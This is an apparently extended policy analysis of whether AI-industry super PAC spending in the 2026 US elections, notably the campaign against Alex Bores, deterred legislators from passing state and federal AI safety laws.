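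The attack also made more people pay attention to AI. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist, told The Information that the issue had become "a litmus test for other candidates". That could help the cause of regulation even though it didn't save Bores. But one race in Manhattan can hardly explain all of a national change in mood that also owed much to data centers and fears about jobs.

### Lasher's own advantages

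The outcome may have depended mainly on things unrelated to AI. Lasher had the support of Governor Hochul and of Nadler, who was leaving the seat, as well as $10 million from Bloomberg. He ran on housing, the cost of living and his long experience in Democratic politics. According to Transformer, prediction markets already gave him a large lead in early March, when no poll had him in first place.

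Voters also could not easily use the primary to vote for or against AI regulation. Both front-runners had supported the RAISE Act, and Lasher promised in his victory speech to take no direction from either AI company on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment", so a voter who wanted strict rules for AI could choose either man. A voter who wanted to punish the AI industry for interfering might have chosen Bores, or might have noticed that super PACs with ties to Anthropic were advertising for him and chosen Lasher, whom they saw as independent of both sides.

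AI was probably not the deciding issue for most voters. Rogelberg cites a Blue Rose Research survey in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked 29th out of 39. The survey was national, and Manhattan Democrats who had seen months of advertising about Bores may have cared more about AI.

### Why one race cannot settle the argument

Nobody knows how many votes Bores would have won if the AI industry had ignored him, so very different accounts of the race fit the result equally well. The figures below are invented, and the last column shows the share he actually received.

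| Account of the race | Share with no AI money | Effect of the attack ads | Effect of the money and attention the attack brought him | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ads worked and his allies nearly made up for them | 36% | −8 | +7 | 35% |
| The attack backfired | 20% | −2 | +17 | 35% |
| Neither made much difference | 35% | −1 | +1 | 35% |

In the second account, the attack was a disaster for Leading the Future even though its ads reduced Bores's vote. People who call the campaign a failure and people who call it a success may therefore agree about what the ads did, and disagree only about how much of the help for Bores resulted from them. Some of that help would have come without an attack. Public First also spent $1.6 million on Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina congresswoman, although Leading the Future spent nothing against her.

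The best evidence about the effect of the attack ads alone comes from before May, when the attackers had spent far more than the groups defending Bores. His support was 19% in both Hart's March poll and another firm's late April poll, so the early ads did not make it collapse. They may still have stopped him from winning over undecided voters, and Lasher had reached 28% in the April poll.

The last weeks offer a similar test of the money spent to support Bores. In mid-May, an Emerson poll had Lasher ahead by 2 points, with 32% of voters undecided. Public First then spent at least $9 million in the final 18 days, and Lasher won by 4 points. The 2-point change is well within the poll's margin of error, but it gives no sign that the late money helped Bores catch up. The money may have come too late, or paid for ads shown to people who had already seen dozens. Or it may have prevented a bigger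 defeat while Bloomberg's money was helping Lasher.

### What another legislator could infer

The evidence from this race is fairly reassuring for a legislator who worries that sponsoring an AI bill would make her the next target. Think Big spent against only one candidate in the 2026 cycle. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that the network was unlikely to attack anyone else on that scale, and Kovacevich also doubted that such a battle would happen again soon. However, the network could change its strategy before the next election, and it had $31.5 million left at the end of June, according to Axios. That would have paid for almost four more attacks of the same size.

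A legislator would also want to know whether anyone would spend money to defend her. Brad Carson of Public First said his side "would welcome another fight like Bores", but the finances are less encouraging. Jobs and Democracy PAC put about four-fifths of its independent spending into this race and had only $670,390 left at the end of September. Answering four attacks on the same scale would cost about $60 million. Public First's nonprofit had raised more than that by the summer, but Anthropic has barred the use of its gifts in elections. Bores's defenders also spent more than twice as much as his attackers. If they have to do so every time, Leading the Future could exhaust their funds by attacking more candidates than they can afford to defend.

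Bores was also an unusually appealing candidate to defend. He had written one of the best-known AI safety laws in the country, could discuss the technology in detail and was running in the country's largest media market. A legislator from a small town who co-wrote a narrower bill might get only a statement of support and a few thousand dollars. In all three of the invented accounts above, the attack ads reduce their target's vote. A legislator who expects no help should therefore expect to be worse off if she is attacked, even if she believes that the attack on Bores backfired.

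An incumbent attacked in her own primary may also have more to lose than Bores did, since she could lose the job she already has, while he was running for a seat he had never held. On the other hand, Bores got his bill through the legislature before the attack began, and the network's spending on the race could not undo that. A legislator who cares more about passing one law than about reaching higher office might look at his career and decide that the consequences were acceptable.

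Lasher is a more appealing model than Bores for most ambitious politicians. He supported the same act, let Bores take the attacks for it, and is going to Congress. Legislators who follow his example can still vote for AI safety laws, but they will need a colleague who is willing to write them.

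## The other races of 2026 and the national result

Leading the Future paid for attacks on only one candidate, but it spent $29 million supporting others, and Public First backed candidates of its own. The results of those races matter for deterrence too, because legislators have less reason to fear a network whose candidates keep losing.

### Counting the money

*AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The figure comes from White's tracker, which counts independent expenditures that super PACs report to the FEC. It leaves out races for governor and state legislature, and advertising that nonprofits don't have to report.

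The two main networks account for about $64 million of the total. Most of the rest came from smaller groups, such as the Guardrails Alliance, which tech workers fund, and the conservative Alliance for a Better Future. A count of only the main networks will therefore be about a fifth lower, and older counts are lower still. The same tracker showed $55.5 million in mid-August, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Jenkins, 2026).

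The table combines figures from Citation Needed's *Leading the Future* with Transformer's figures for Public First's Democratic and Republican committees. The Republican committee's figures are from *Defending Our Values PAC* (2026).

| Network | Supporting candidates | Opposing candidates | Share spent on opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $29.4 million | $8.2 million | 22% |
| Public First | $24.9 million | $1.4 million | 5% |

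Public First spent its $1.4 million against three Republicans: Daniel Franzese in Florida, Briscoe Cain in Texas and Gabe Evans, a Colorado congressman. It also supported a rival of Franzese's and a rival of Cain's, so its spending against those two looks like an ordinary attempt to help its preferred candidates win rather than a warning to other politicians.

Bloomberg reported in November that Public First had spent over $63 million, more than twice what its super PACs reported spending. The higher figure probably includes the nonprofit's own advertising and spending outside federal races. Leading the Future's federal total also omits some of its spending. Its committees raised at least $80.8 million, spent $37.6 million on federal candidates and ended the cycle with just over $20 million. That leaves more than $20 million in spending on staff, state politics and other costs.

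### Why win rates mislead

According to Bloomberg, 10 of Public First's 17 congressional candidates won. Transformer found that four of Leading the Future's five best-funded candidates in races decided by mid-April had won. But a network can achieve almost any win rate by choosing easy enough races.

White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that the crypto network Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favorite and 10 of the 18 competitive races. Its overall win rate was 91%, close to the 92% it advertised, but about half of the $154.5 million it spent went to the losing side.

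Even the results in competitive races are hard to interpret. A group that wins half its toss-ups has done no better than chance, and in a year when one party does very badly, a group that supports that party's candidates will lose most of them however good its ads are. Citation Needed's *Elections* uses race ratings from late October, months after most of the AI money had gone into primaries, so if early spending helped a candidate so much that her seat became safe, that money would look wasted.

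A win may also do little for the network's cause. White's tracker generally counts a goal as achieved if a supported candidate wins or an opposed one loses. By that rule, the New York primary was a success for Leading the Future, even though the winner had co-sponsored the same AI safety law as the loser.

Public First had a similar problem in Texas, where it supported Alexandra Mealer, a Republican running for the House. She told the Texas Tribune that she wanted uniform national rules with safeguards and would help write President Trump's AI framework into law. The framework calls for Congress to override state AI laws the administration considers too burdensome, while Public First wants to preserve state authority. If Mealer won and voted as she said she would, Public First might have paid to elect a supporter of preemption.

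### The spring primaries

The first AI-funded contests were the March primaries in Texas, North Carolina and Illinois. American Mission, Leading the Future's Republican committee, concentrated in Texas on seats where the incumbent was retiring. It spent $747,550 on Chris Gober and $511,025 on Jessica Steinmann, and both won their nominations outright.

Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* argues that these two races were never close, because a Texas primary goes to a runoff unless somebody wins more than half the vote. That is probably right about who would have won, but the money may have helped Gober avoid a runoff. American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising for Gober, according to the Tribune, and ads have more effect when voters don't know the candidates.

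In Lubbock, the network stayed out of the first round to see who was ahead. The businessman Tom Sell won 40% of the vote in that round, more than double any rival's share, and the network then spent about $579,000 supporting him in the opening weeks of the runoff. When a network backs a candidate who is already far ahead, his victory provides very little evidence of its power.

In North Carolina, American Mission spent $509,067 on Laurie Buckhout, who won her Republican primary by five points. Valerie Foushee, the Democratic congresswoman whom Public First supported, also won. Transformer's *All Activity* shows that the network reported nearly all of its spending on her in five days in late February.

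Illinois is more useful because Leading the Future backed two similar candidates there and got opposite results. Its Democratic committee, Think Big, spent $1.4 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr. and $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean. Both were former House members, and the committee's ads praised both for voting for the Affordable Care Act (Duong, 2026). Bean won her primary and Jackson lost his. Jackson had served a prison sentence for misusing campaign money, and the ads did not overcome whatever doubts voters had about him.

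Brian Roberts, who teaches government at the University of Texas at Austin, told the Tribune that AI groups were spending on people who already agreed with them. "The strategy is to elect kindred spirits," he said. This strategy replaces legislators, and it works only if the network's candidates win and then stay loyal.

Ian Vandewalker of the Brennan Center for Justice, who studies money in politics, thought the spending could also deter legislators. He said policymakers "across the board" would probably listen to an industry that had spent so much and might be afraid to anger it. Both men could be right, since the spending could help elect a new member who already dislikes regulation and also deter her colleagues, who can see who paid for her ads.

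Leading the Future spent $8.2 million against Bores in Manhattan, but it also spent $1.1 million to support Ritchie Torres in the Bronx and nearly $1 million to support Joseph Morelle upstate, both Democratic members of the House. This contrast was especially visible to New York Democrats, who might want the network's help as much as they feared its attacks.

### The target it left alone

Leading the Future's federal filings show no spending against Scott Wiener, and Public First's show none for him, although his record made him an obvious target. As a California state senator, he wrote SB 53 and a stricter AI safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Like Bores, he ran for an open House seat in 2026, in San Francisco.

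The network left Wiener alone, which is a problem for the theory that it was building a reputation for punishing legislators who write AI laws. In Kreps and Wilson's model, a chain store loses its reputation for fighting rivals the first time it lets one open. Wiener was at least as well known for AI regulation as Bores, so if legislators were watching closely, leaving him alone should have made them less afraid.

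The network may have had good reasons to stay out of Wiener's race. He had represented San Francisco in the state senate for almost a decade, so an attack might have failed in front of a national audience. Leading the Future had also said it could accept the RAISE Act as signed, and the final act resembles SB 53, so attacking Wiener for SB 53 would have been awkward. By the time Californians voted in June, the attack on Bores had also drawn millions of dollars to his defense. By deterring the network, Bores's allies may have protected Wiener without spending anything on him, as the theory of counter-spending predicts.

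### State races

Trackers of federal campaign spending omit state races, which matter most for state AI laws. Meta planned to spend $65 million on state politics, according to Jenkins. That would fund 130 campaigns at $500,000 each. A Meta-backed committee spent more than $1.2 million in Texas's state primaries, including races for the legislature.

Leading the Future's main investment in state politics was the $5 million it pledged to help Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida. WYSU (2026) calls the state a hotspot in the fight over state AI rules. Backing a governor is an efficient way for the group to stop state laws, because a governor can veto bills even if the group hasn't deterred legislators from writing them.

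The best-documented case of a legislator defying pressure also comes from a state race. Doug Fiefia, a Republican member of the Utah House, wrote an AI transparency bill that the White House pressured him to drop. He then ran for the state senate, criticizing AI super PACs and rich tech donors. He won in June, Axios reported, and said he would keep working on AI policy.

Fiefia's victory shows that a Republican can oppose both the AI industry and a Republican White House on this issue and still win a Republican primary. He might still have lost if he had faced an attack as large as the one on Bores. A state legislator who has never faced $8 million of hostile ads might think Bores's experience is a better guide to what such ads would do.

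### The retreat before November

After the primaries, AI groups largely avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. If that share applies to the $59.2 million the two main networks had spent by then, about $3 million went to those elections. WIRED found that Leading the Future ultimately spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

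Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a group that campaigns against corporate influence, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". *Big Tech's Millions Backfired in the Midterms*, an essay in the magazine In These Times by two organizers for the advocacy group Make the Road Action, makes the stronger claim that Leading the Future pulled back because it worried that its support would hurt its candidates. Claypool and the organizers all oppose the industry, but the claim is plausible, since most AI groups had already been running ads that did not mention AI.

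The network may have avoided spending heavily in the close November races for a reason unrelated to voters' views on AI. Those races decided which party would control Congress, so heavy spending in them would have angered one party, and the network wants allies in both. In a Democratic primary for a safe seat, it can support a candidate without hurting either party.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, seems to have lost faith in the project before election day. According to Stan, he said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The remark carries some weight because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had together given Leading the Future $25 million. But Altman had a reason to distance his company from an unpopular campaign.

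Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, described its purpose differently, telling Axios in the summer that its money would go on "building a deep bench of pro-innovation champions". By that standard, winning a safe seat is a success, because the new member might stay in Congress for decades. But electing allies gives a legislator who is already in office no particular reason to be afraid.

### "Data Center Darline"

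The network spent heavily in one competitive general election, supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline".

Reports of what the network spent on Graham vary. White put it at nearly $4.1 million the morning after the vote, Stan reported $4.8 million a day later, and Citation Needed's page on the network now shows $5.2 million. Late filings probably explain the increase. The money came from American Mission and from Building the Future, the network's committee for candidates who favor data centers. That backing probably made Andrews's nickname for Graham easier to believe.

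It is tempting to conclude that the AI money sank Graham. But Republicans also lost Senate seats in states where AI groups had spent little or nothing:

| State where Democrats gained a Senate seat | AI super PAC money behind the losing Republican |
|---|---|
| South Carolina | $5.2 million |
| Maine | $810,000 |
| Iowa | $171,000 |
| Kansas | $81,000 |
| North Carolina | None recorded |

Kansas is about as Republican as South Carolina, and its Republican senator lost with almost no help from AI groups, so Graham might also have lost without the network's support. The result doesn't show whether any votes the ads won her outnumbered any she lost because of the nickname. It does show that $5.2 million was not enough to save a Republican in a normally safe state that year.

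### AI money as a campaign issue

Andrews was one of many Democrats who campaigned against the tech industry. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) found ads about holding tech companies accountable in 136 races for Congress and governor, including 86% of the Senate races rated toss-ups. Democratic campaigns ran them more than four times as often as Republican campaigns did. The group found only two Democratic ads from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned Big Tech.

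Tech Oversight argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for these ads unless their own polling had shown that the message worked. The spending is reasonable evidence of what campaigns believed, but message tests often exaggerate how much an argument moves voters. The group also wants Democrats to keep using the message, so it has a reason to say that it works.

A few campaigns made an issue of the AI money itself. In North Carolina's 1st district, a general-election ad attacked Buckhout, the Republican nominee, for having the support of an AI super PAC. Leading the Future had spent $509,000 to help her win the nomination in March. The Guardrails Alliance, a rival group, spent $612,000 against her in the general election, and the Democratic incumbent, Don Davis, kept his seat.

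Buckhout might have lost anyway in such a good year for Democrats, but her experience would worry a candidate thinking of seeking the industry's help. If support from AI groups becomes an embarrassment, those groups lose part of their ability to reward allies, and legislators may hesitate to oppose AI safety laws for fear of ads about who paid for their campaigns.

The threat of punishment doesn't depend on popularity in the same way, because attack ads can be about other subjects, such as the one about Bores and Palantir, and voters may never connect them to the AI industry.

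### Backlash or a Democratic wave

Democrats won almost everywhere in November. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that they gained at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their most since 1993. President Trump's unpopularity would have defeated many Republicans whatever the AI industry did.

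The results for Public First's candidates help to distinguish the wave from a backlash against the industry. In Fortune's count of the closest races, most Republicans with money from either Public First or Leading the Future lost. If voters had mainly wanted to punish opponents of AI regulation, the Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. In Alabama, for example, Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win his primary, but he lost in November even though Republicans had redrawn the district in their own favor. Few voters could have known which network had backed which Republican, so it is not surprising that they made no distinction.

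The Make the Road organizers point out that six of the eight politicians who took the most money from Palantir executives lost. They also say that about half of all incumbents who took money from the company lost. Neither figure shows that the money hurt them, because the organizers don't compare Republicans who took it with Republicans in equally competitive seats who did not.

One of the examples is harder to explain by the national swing towards Democrats, which should not have hurt a Democratic incumbent. Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from Los Angeles who was friendly to the tech industry, lost to a more progressive candidate in what Punchbowl News called an "AI proxy battle". But many left-wing challengers did well that year for reasons that had nothing to do with AI, so the race is only suggestive evidence that AI affected the result.

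Counter-spending explains little of Leading the Future's record outside New York. Public First's super PACs spent in only one of the eight races where the network spent most, the contest over Bores, which received 57% of Public First's reported federal spending. Elsewhere, Public First mostly supported candidates whom nobody in the AI industry was attacking. It did help to defeat Evans in Colorado, spending about $600,000 against him. Larsen's super PAC had also spent $977,000 in the Democratic primary to help Manny Rutinel, who went on to beat Evans. But Evans was also a Republican in a competitive district in a very bad year for his party.

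Ballot measures gave the clearest sign of public anger, which voters could express there without choosing a party. They voted to stop, pause or restrict data centers in 40 of 41 measures on the subject, according to *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). A Wall Street Journal poll found that 56% of voters considered data centers a key issue in their choice for Congress.

Even so, opposing data centers did not always win votes. In Utah, Karianne Lisonbee challenged Representative Blake Moore in the Republican primary and made his position on a huge proposed data center one of her main issues. Moore won without opposing the project outright. He said data centers were important for national security and that local communities should have a say over water. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) concluded that AI did not seem to have decided votes outside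 some local races and ballot measures.

Anger about data centers is also different from support for AI safety laws. People who vote against a data center may be thinking about their electricity bills, water or noise. Tech Oversight found its 136 races by searching ads for terms such as "data center", "big tech" and "kids online", and its published list has no term for catastrophic risk or for the safety plans that SB 53 and the RAISE Act require. A legislator could conclude from these results that criticizing AI companies is now safe, even popular. She could then criticize them by opposing a data center in her district, which takes much less effort than writing a law on how they test their models.

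## What legislators did with AI bills while the money was being spent

If the threat of spending worked, legislators should have begun to avoid AI safety laws after Leading the Future launched in August 2025. They might have written fewer AI safety bills, found fewer cosponsors, weakened the texts, let bills die without a vote or stopped talking about the subject. But all of this also happens when legislators face no such threat. MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation*, an online bill tracker, puts the average share of state bills that become law at under 15%. The failure of an AI bill is therefore weak evidence of deterrence unless the bill's problems began after Leading the Future could have caused them and nothing else explains them equally well.

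On July 1, 2025, eight weeks before the launch, the Senate voted 99–1 to take the moratorium on state AI laws out of the budget bill. The vote is a rough baseline for senators' positions on preemption, because those who feared AI money should then have become more willing to override the states. The margin exaggerates how much senators liked AI regulation. The moratorium offered no federal rules in exchange, and its main sponsor, Ted Cruz of Texas, voted to remove it once it was clearly going to lose. Senators could also vote for removal without having to write or defend a rule for AI companies.

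### Counting the bills

State legislators kept introducing AI bills, with 1,208 in 2025 (MultiState, *2025 State of State AI Policy*) and 1,561 in the first months of 2026 (MultiState, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation Tracker 2026*). *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026), written for a technology policy center at New York University, counts enacted laws. The table shows the numbers of bills introduced, laws enacted and AI safety laws.

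| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-related bills introduced | 1,208 (whole year) | 1,561 (to March) |
| AI laws enacted by July 1 | 121 | 109 |
| States that had enacted one by July 1 | 39 | 29 |
| Enacted AI laws with sponsors from both parties | 32% | 31% |
| AI safety laws enacted | 2 | 1 |

MultiState defines AI bills very broadly. It includes bills on task forces, self-driving cars and facial recognition, and even bills to attract AI investment, which Leading the Future would have no reason to oppose. Of the 144 AI laws MultiState counted for 2025, 67 dealt with deepfakes and only 28 placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Two of those 28 were AI safety laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

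Narrower counts also show little sign of a retreat. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI 2025 SUPPLEMENTAL* (2025) lists 210 industry-focused bills for that year. *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026) reports that the forum's policy director, Justine Gluck, saw more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, some of them from Republicans. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) also describes bipartisan interest. CCIA is a tech industry association, so it has a reason to make state regulation look like a growing problem.

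The drop from 39 states with new AI laws to 29 looks more like a sign of deterrence. Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota hold regular sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could explain up to four of the ten fewer states. Ten of the states without a new AI law were still in session on July 1. Babwah Brennen suspects that federal pressure deterred some of the others. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome" and threatening to withhold federal broadband money from states that had them. But states under full Republican control were almost as likely to have passed an AI law (61%) as states under full Democratic control (69%), and Babwah Brennen found no clear link between passing a law and the amount of broadband money at risk.

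Legislators did turn to chatbots. Only two states passed laws on companion chatbots in 2025, but 14 passed laws on these or similar products in the first half of 2026. A legislator who feared the AI industry might well choose a chatbot bill over an AI safety bill, but she might also choose it because Trump's order exempted child safety laws or because parents in her district were asking for one. Leading the Future also supports protecting children online, so fear of the White House and fear of the super PAC would both have led her toward a chatbot bill.

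Few states tried to pass AI safety laws in 2026. Only Illinois succeeded, while Connecticut enacted just one part of the California and New York model, protection for whistleblowers at AI developers. Fear of campaign spending could explain this, but so could the success of the earlier laws. Dougherty (2026), in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, cites lawmakers' estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up about 40% of the American AI market. Developers who want to sell there must already publish safety plans, so a legislator in a small state gains less by requiring them too.

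A count of bills also leaves out legislators who refused to sponsor one. According to the Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left*, Encode AI and another advocacy group registered lobbyists in Utah and Tennessee before Republicans there introduced AI safety bills. If three legislators turn down such a group because they fear campaign spending against them, and a fourth agrees to sponsor its bill, the count shows only the sponsored bill.

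### What New York gave up

On December 19, 2025, a month after Leading the Future named Bores its target, Governor Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators rewrite it. New York governors often make such deals, known as chapter amendments, in which the governor signs a bill as passed and the legislature then passes a second bill to change it. Hochul signed the second bill, S 8828, on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *News New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

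City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025) reports that Governor Hochul opened the talks by proposing a text nearly identical to California's law. The table shows how far legislators moved her from that text. The fine amounts are from Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act*, eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* and Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

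| | Passed in June 2025 | Hochul's proposal | Final deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to report a safety incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What a developer must report | Incidents, and threats it believes are imminent | Only incidents that have definitely happened | Incidents it reasonably believes have happened |
| Highest fine for a first violation | $10 million | $1 million | $1 million |
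| Test for which developers the law covers | Computing cost | Revenue | Revenue |
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | No |

A successful threat would produce a weaker law like this one, but Hochul had other reasons to weaken the bill. According to eWeek, industry groups that had held fundraisers for her pushed for the changes, so she may have been hoping for donations or responding to ordinary lobbying. Copying California also let her sign a law that large developers had already adjusted to. MultiState notes that she has changed about one in seven of the bills that reached her, more than any of her predecessors. Renegotiating a bill was therefore not unusual for her, although some of those changes were technical and this one replaced most of the act.

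The threat didn't appear to deter the sponsors. With Leading the Future already campaigning against Bores, the legislature's side rejected Hochul's first offer and won back the 72-hour deadline, more detailed safety plans and a new state office to oversee AI. Andrew Gounardes, the act's sponsor in the state senate, said "we fought back" against tech investors who were trying to write their own law. Bores said the deal had shown that California's law was "not the ceiling on AI safety". Both men had an interest in calling the compromise a victory, but the provisions they won back are in the final text.

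New York's AI safety bill lost its ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk, and none of the three state AI safety laws now has one. If AI money deterred anything in New York, it was most likely this ban, because it would have let the state stop a product rather than ask for documents about it. But California had left out such a ban before the attack on Bores began, so Hochul could have got the idea of dropping it without being threatened.

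### Illinois adds an audit

Leading the Future spent about $2.5 million on the Illinois congressional primaries of March 2026. Two months later, the state's legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The vote was 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House, according to AnIntent, which cites NBC News. All five opponents were Republicans, according to Dougherty. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6.

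SB 315 closely follows the California and New York laws, but it is the only state law that requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check whether they are following their own safety plans. These developers must also report safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the planning and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

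Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocate who helped shape the bill, pointed out to Dougherty that a developer could write an inadequate safety plan, follow it exactly and pass the audit. Even so, the legislators were probably not trying to avoid trouble with the industry, because they went further than New York and kept the audit requirement after TechNet, a coalition of tech executives, objected to it in committee.

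SB 315 passed the House without a single no vote, so the attack on Bores had not made AI safety laws too dangerous to support. But voting for the bill took less courage than that result suggests, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. OpenAI's president was one of Leading the Future's biggest donors. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI had opposed similar bills before but now called the spread of matching state laws "reverse federalism". Legislators had little reason to expect an attack for backing a bill that OpenAI had endorsed. They had also just got through their primaries, and the network could not have punished all 162 of them.

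California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025, about a month after the network launched. So all three of the country's AI safety laws became law under the threat of the network's spending, in three of the four states where it had said it would start.

### Utah, Florida and Colorado

Doug Fiefia's Utah bill, HB 286, did fail because of a threat, but the threat came from the White House. The bill would have made large AI developers publish safety and child-protection plans and protected employees who raised concerns. A House committee backed it unanimously, according to News From The States. Then, on February 12, 2026, the White House sent a one-sentence memo calling the bill "unfixable". Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) reports that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to set the bill aside a few days later.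 It never got a final vote.

As with the Plan B alert in 2012, the timing makes the message the most likely cause. Utah's bills on deepfakes and companion chatbots went ahead, so its legislators hadn't lost interest in AI in general. Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) found the same fear of angering the White House among Republicans in several states. Some of that fear is probably electoral, because a president can endorse a primary challenger, but it can't be attributed to a super PAC.

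The closest connection between the network's money and a blocked bill is in Florida. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted an AI Bill of Rights, which would have given parents control over their children's chatbots and barred state offices from using Chinese AI tools. It was not an AI safety law, and nothing in it resembled SB 53. The Senate passed it by a wide margin in March 2026 and again in April, but House Speaker Daniel Perez refused both times to let his chamber vote. *Florida Speaker Kills DeSantis AI Safeguards Bill* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Leading the Future had endorsed Perez the week before his second refusal.

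Perez blocked the bill in March, before the endorsement, so the endorsement looks like a reward rather than a cause of his opposition. The White House had contacted him in February, and a source close to the House leadership told Mitchell that he had opposed the bill before that because he wanted Washington to take the lead. He may still have hoped for the industry's support from the start. Cost was not a serious obstacle, since the state's lawyers asked for only $987,062 to enforce the bill, according to The Answer Tampa's *DeSantis' artificial intelligence regulations stall in House*.

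DeSantis complained that no House Republican "could even be bothered to file a bill" for the special session in April. Deterrence could explain that, but so could a speaker who had already said no, since filing a bill he wouldn't bring to the floor would only irritate him. Florida also suggests that a network can get what it wants more cheaply if it has an ally who decides what the chamber votes on, because it then doesn't have to scare the whole chamber.

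Colorado's retreat started too early for Leading the Future to have caused it. In 2024 the state passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help make decisions about jobs, loans and housing. Almost immediately, Governor Jared Polis, the attorney general and the law's own sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, promised in a letter to revise it because of the tech industry's concerns. KUNC's *Colorado’s fierce two-year fight over AI regulation ends with watered-down law* (2026) describes two years of failed negotiations, which ended in May 2026 with SB 189. Companies will have to tell people when they use AI for such a decision, but will no longer have to disclose how the AI helps make it. The bill passed 57–6 in the House and 34–1 in the Senate.

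By then, Elon Musk's company xAI had also sued the state to block the 2024 law, and the Justice Department had joined the case, according to Compliance Hub Wiki. Lobbying, the governor's doubts and the lawsuit are enough to explain the result. Javier Mabrey, a Democrat, voted for SB 189 because he thought some regulation was better than none, but he said on the record that it did "nowhere near enough" and promised to bring the subject back.

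### What legislators said about the threats

Bores told Pluribus News that "we won't be intimidated by a few Trump mega-donors". The statement is weak evidence that spending fails to deter legislators, because backing down would not have spared him the attack.

Fiefia's case is more informative. *Lawmakers face mounting tech opposition over AI rules* (Jenkins, 2025) quotes a statement that Fiefia made with Monique Priestley, a Democratic state representative from Vermont, soon after Leading the Future and two Meta-funded super PACs launched. They said America would win on AI "by earning public trust, not by steamrolling statehouses". Such a statement is easy to make, but Fiefia also introduced HB 286 in the next session, with his own campaign ahead of him.

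Other statements were about federal pressure rather than campaign spending. Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois Senate, was talking about Trump's executive order when she told the Associated Press, "I don't know if you've met Illinois, but we're pretty independent." In March 2026, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials who were pressing legislators in Utah and elsewhere to abandon AI bills. One of the 50, Thad Claggett of Ohio, told Axios he would keep working on his bill to deny AI systems legal personhood but would at some point ask whether the White House had any input.

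The letter is the strongest of these statements. Its signers criticized a president of their own party, which could hurt them politically, and they described pressure on specific people over a specific bill. It suggests that Republican legislators felt able to complain openly about a threat. If many of them had felt a similar threat from Leading the Future, some would probably have complained about that too, especially since attacking rich tech donors is popular. But legislators who gave in to either threat had no reason to speak up.

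Pritzker took the opposite view when he signed SB 315. He said many in Congress were "captive to special interests" that profit from having no rules. Like most of the former members whom Tokaji and Strause interviewed, he was describing other politicians, and he was a Democrat talking about a Republican-controlled Congress.

### Preemption keeps failing

By December 2026 Congress had not passed the national standard that Leading the Future wanted. Republican leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill in late 2025 and gave up. A House bill for a temporary moratorium, HR 5388, did not advance. The White House then published a framework that urged Congress to act, and in June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft called the Great American AI Act. It would set federal rules and, for three years, override state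 laws on developing AI models. Levy reports that leading members of both parties attacked the draft within days. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) reports that nobody had formally introduced it by December.

None of these efforts reached a Senate vote comparable to the 99–1 vote, so we can't tell how many of the 99 senators had changed their minds. The repeated failures are still evidence that the money had not intimidated Congress. Trahan, a Democrat, was now willing to help write a preemption bill, but her draft offered federal rules in return. That addressed the Democrats' main complaint about the 2025 moratorium, so her role doesn't necessarily show that their position had shifted.

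Congress did not pass an AI safety law either. Members had introduced dozens of AI bills in both chambers (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*), and Brad Carson of Public First told CNBC in July that he was seeing more of them. But in September, *'Dumbfounds us all'* (News From The States, 2026) reported that the only measure Congress could plausibly pass before the election was a fairly toothless one on electricity costs. *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington* (Nix, 2026) found that lawmakers faced growing pressure to act but were far from agreeing on how.

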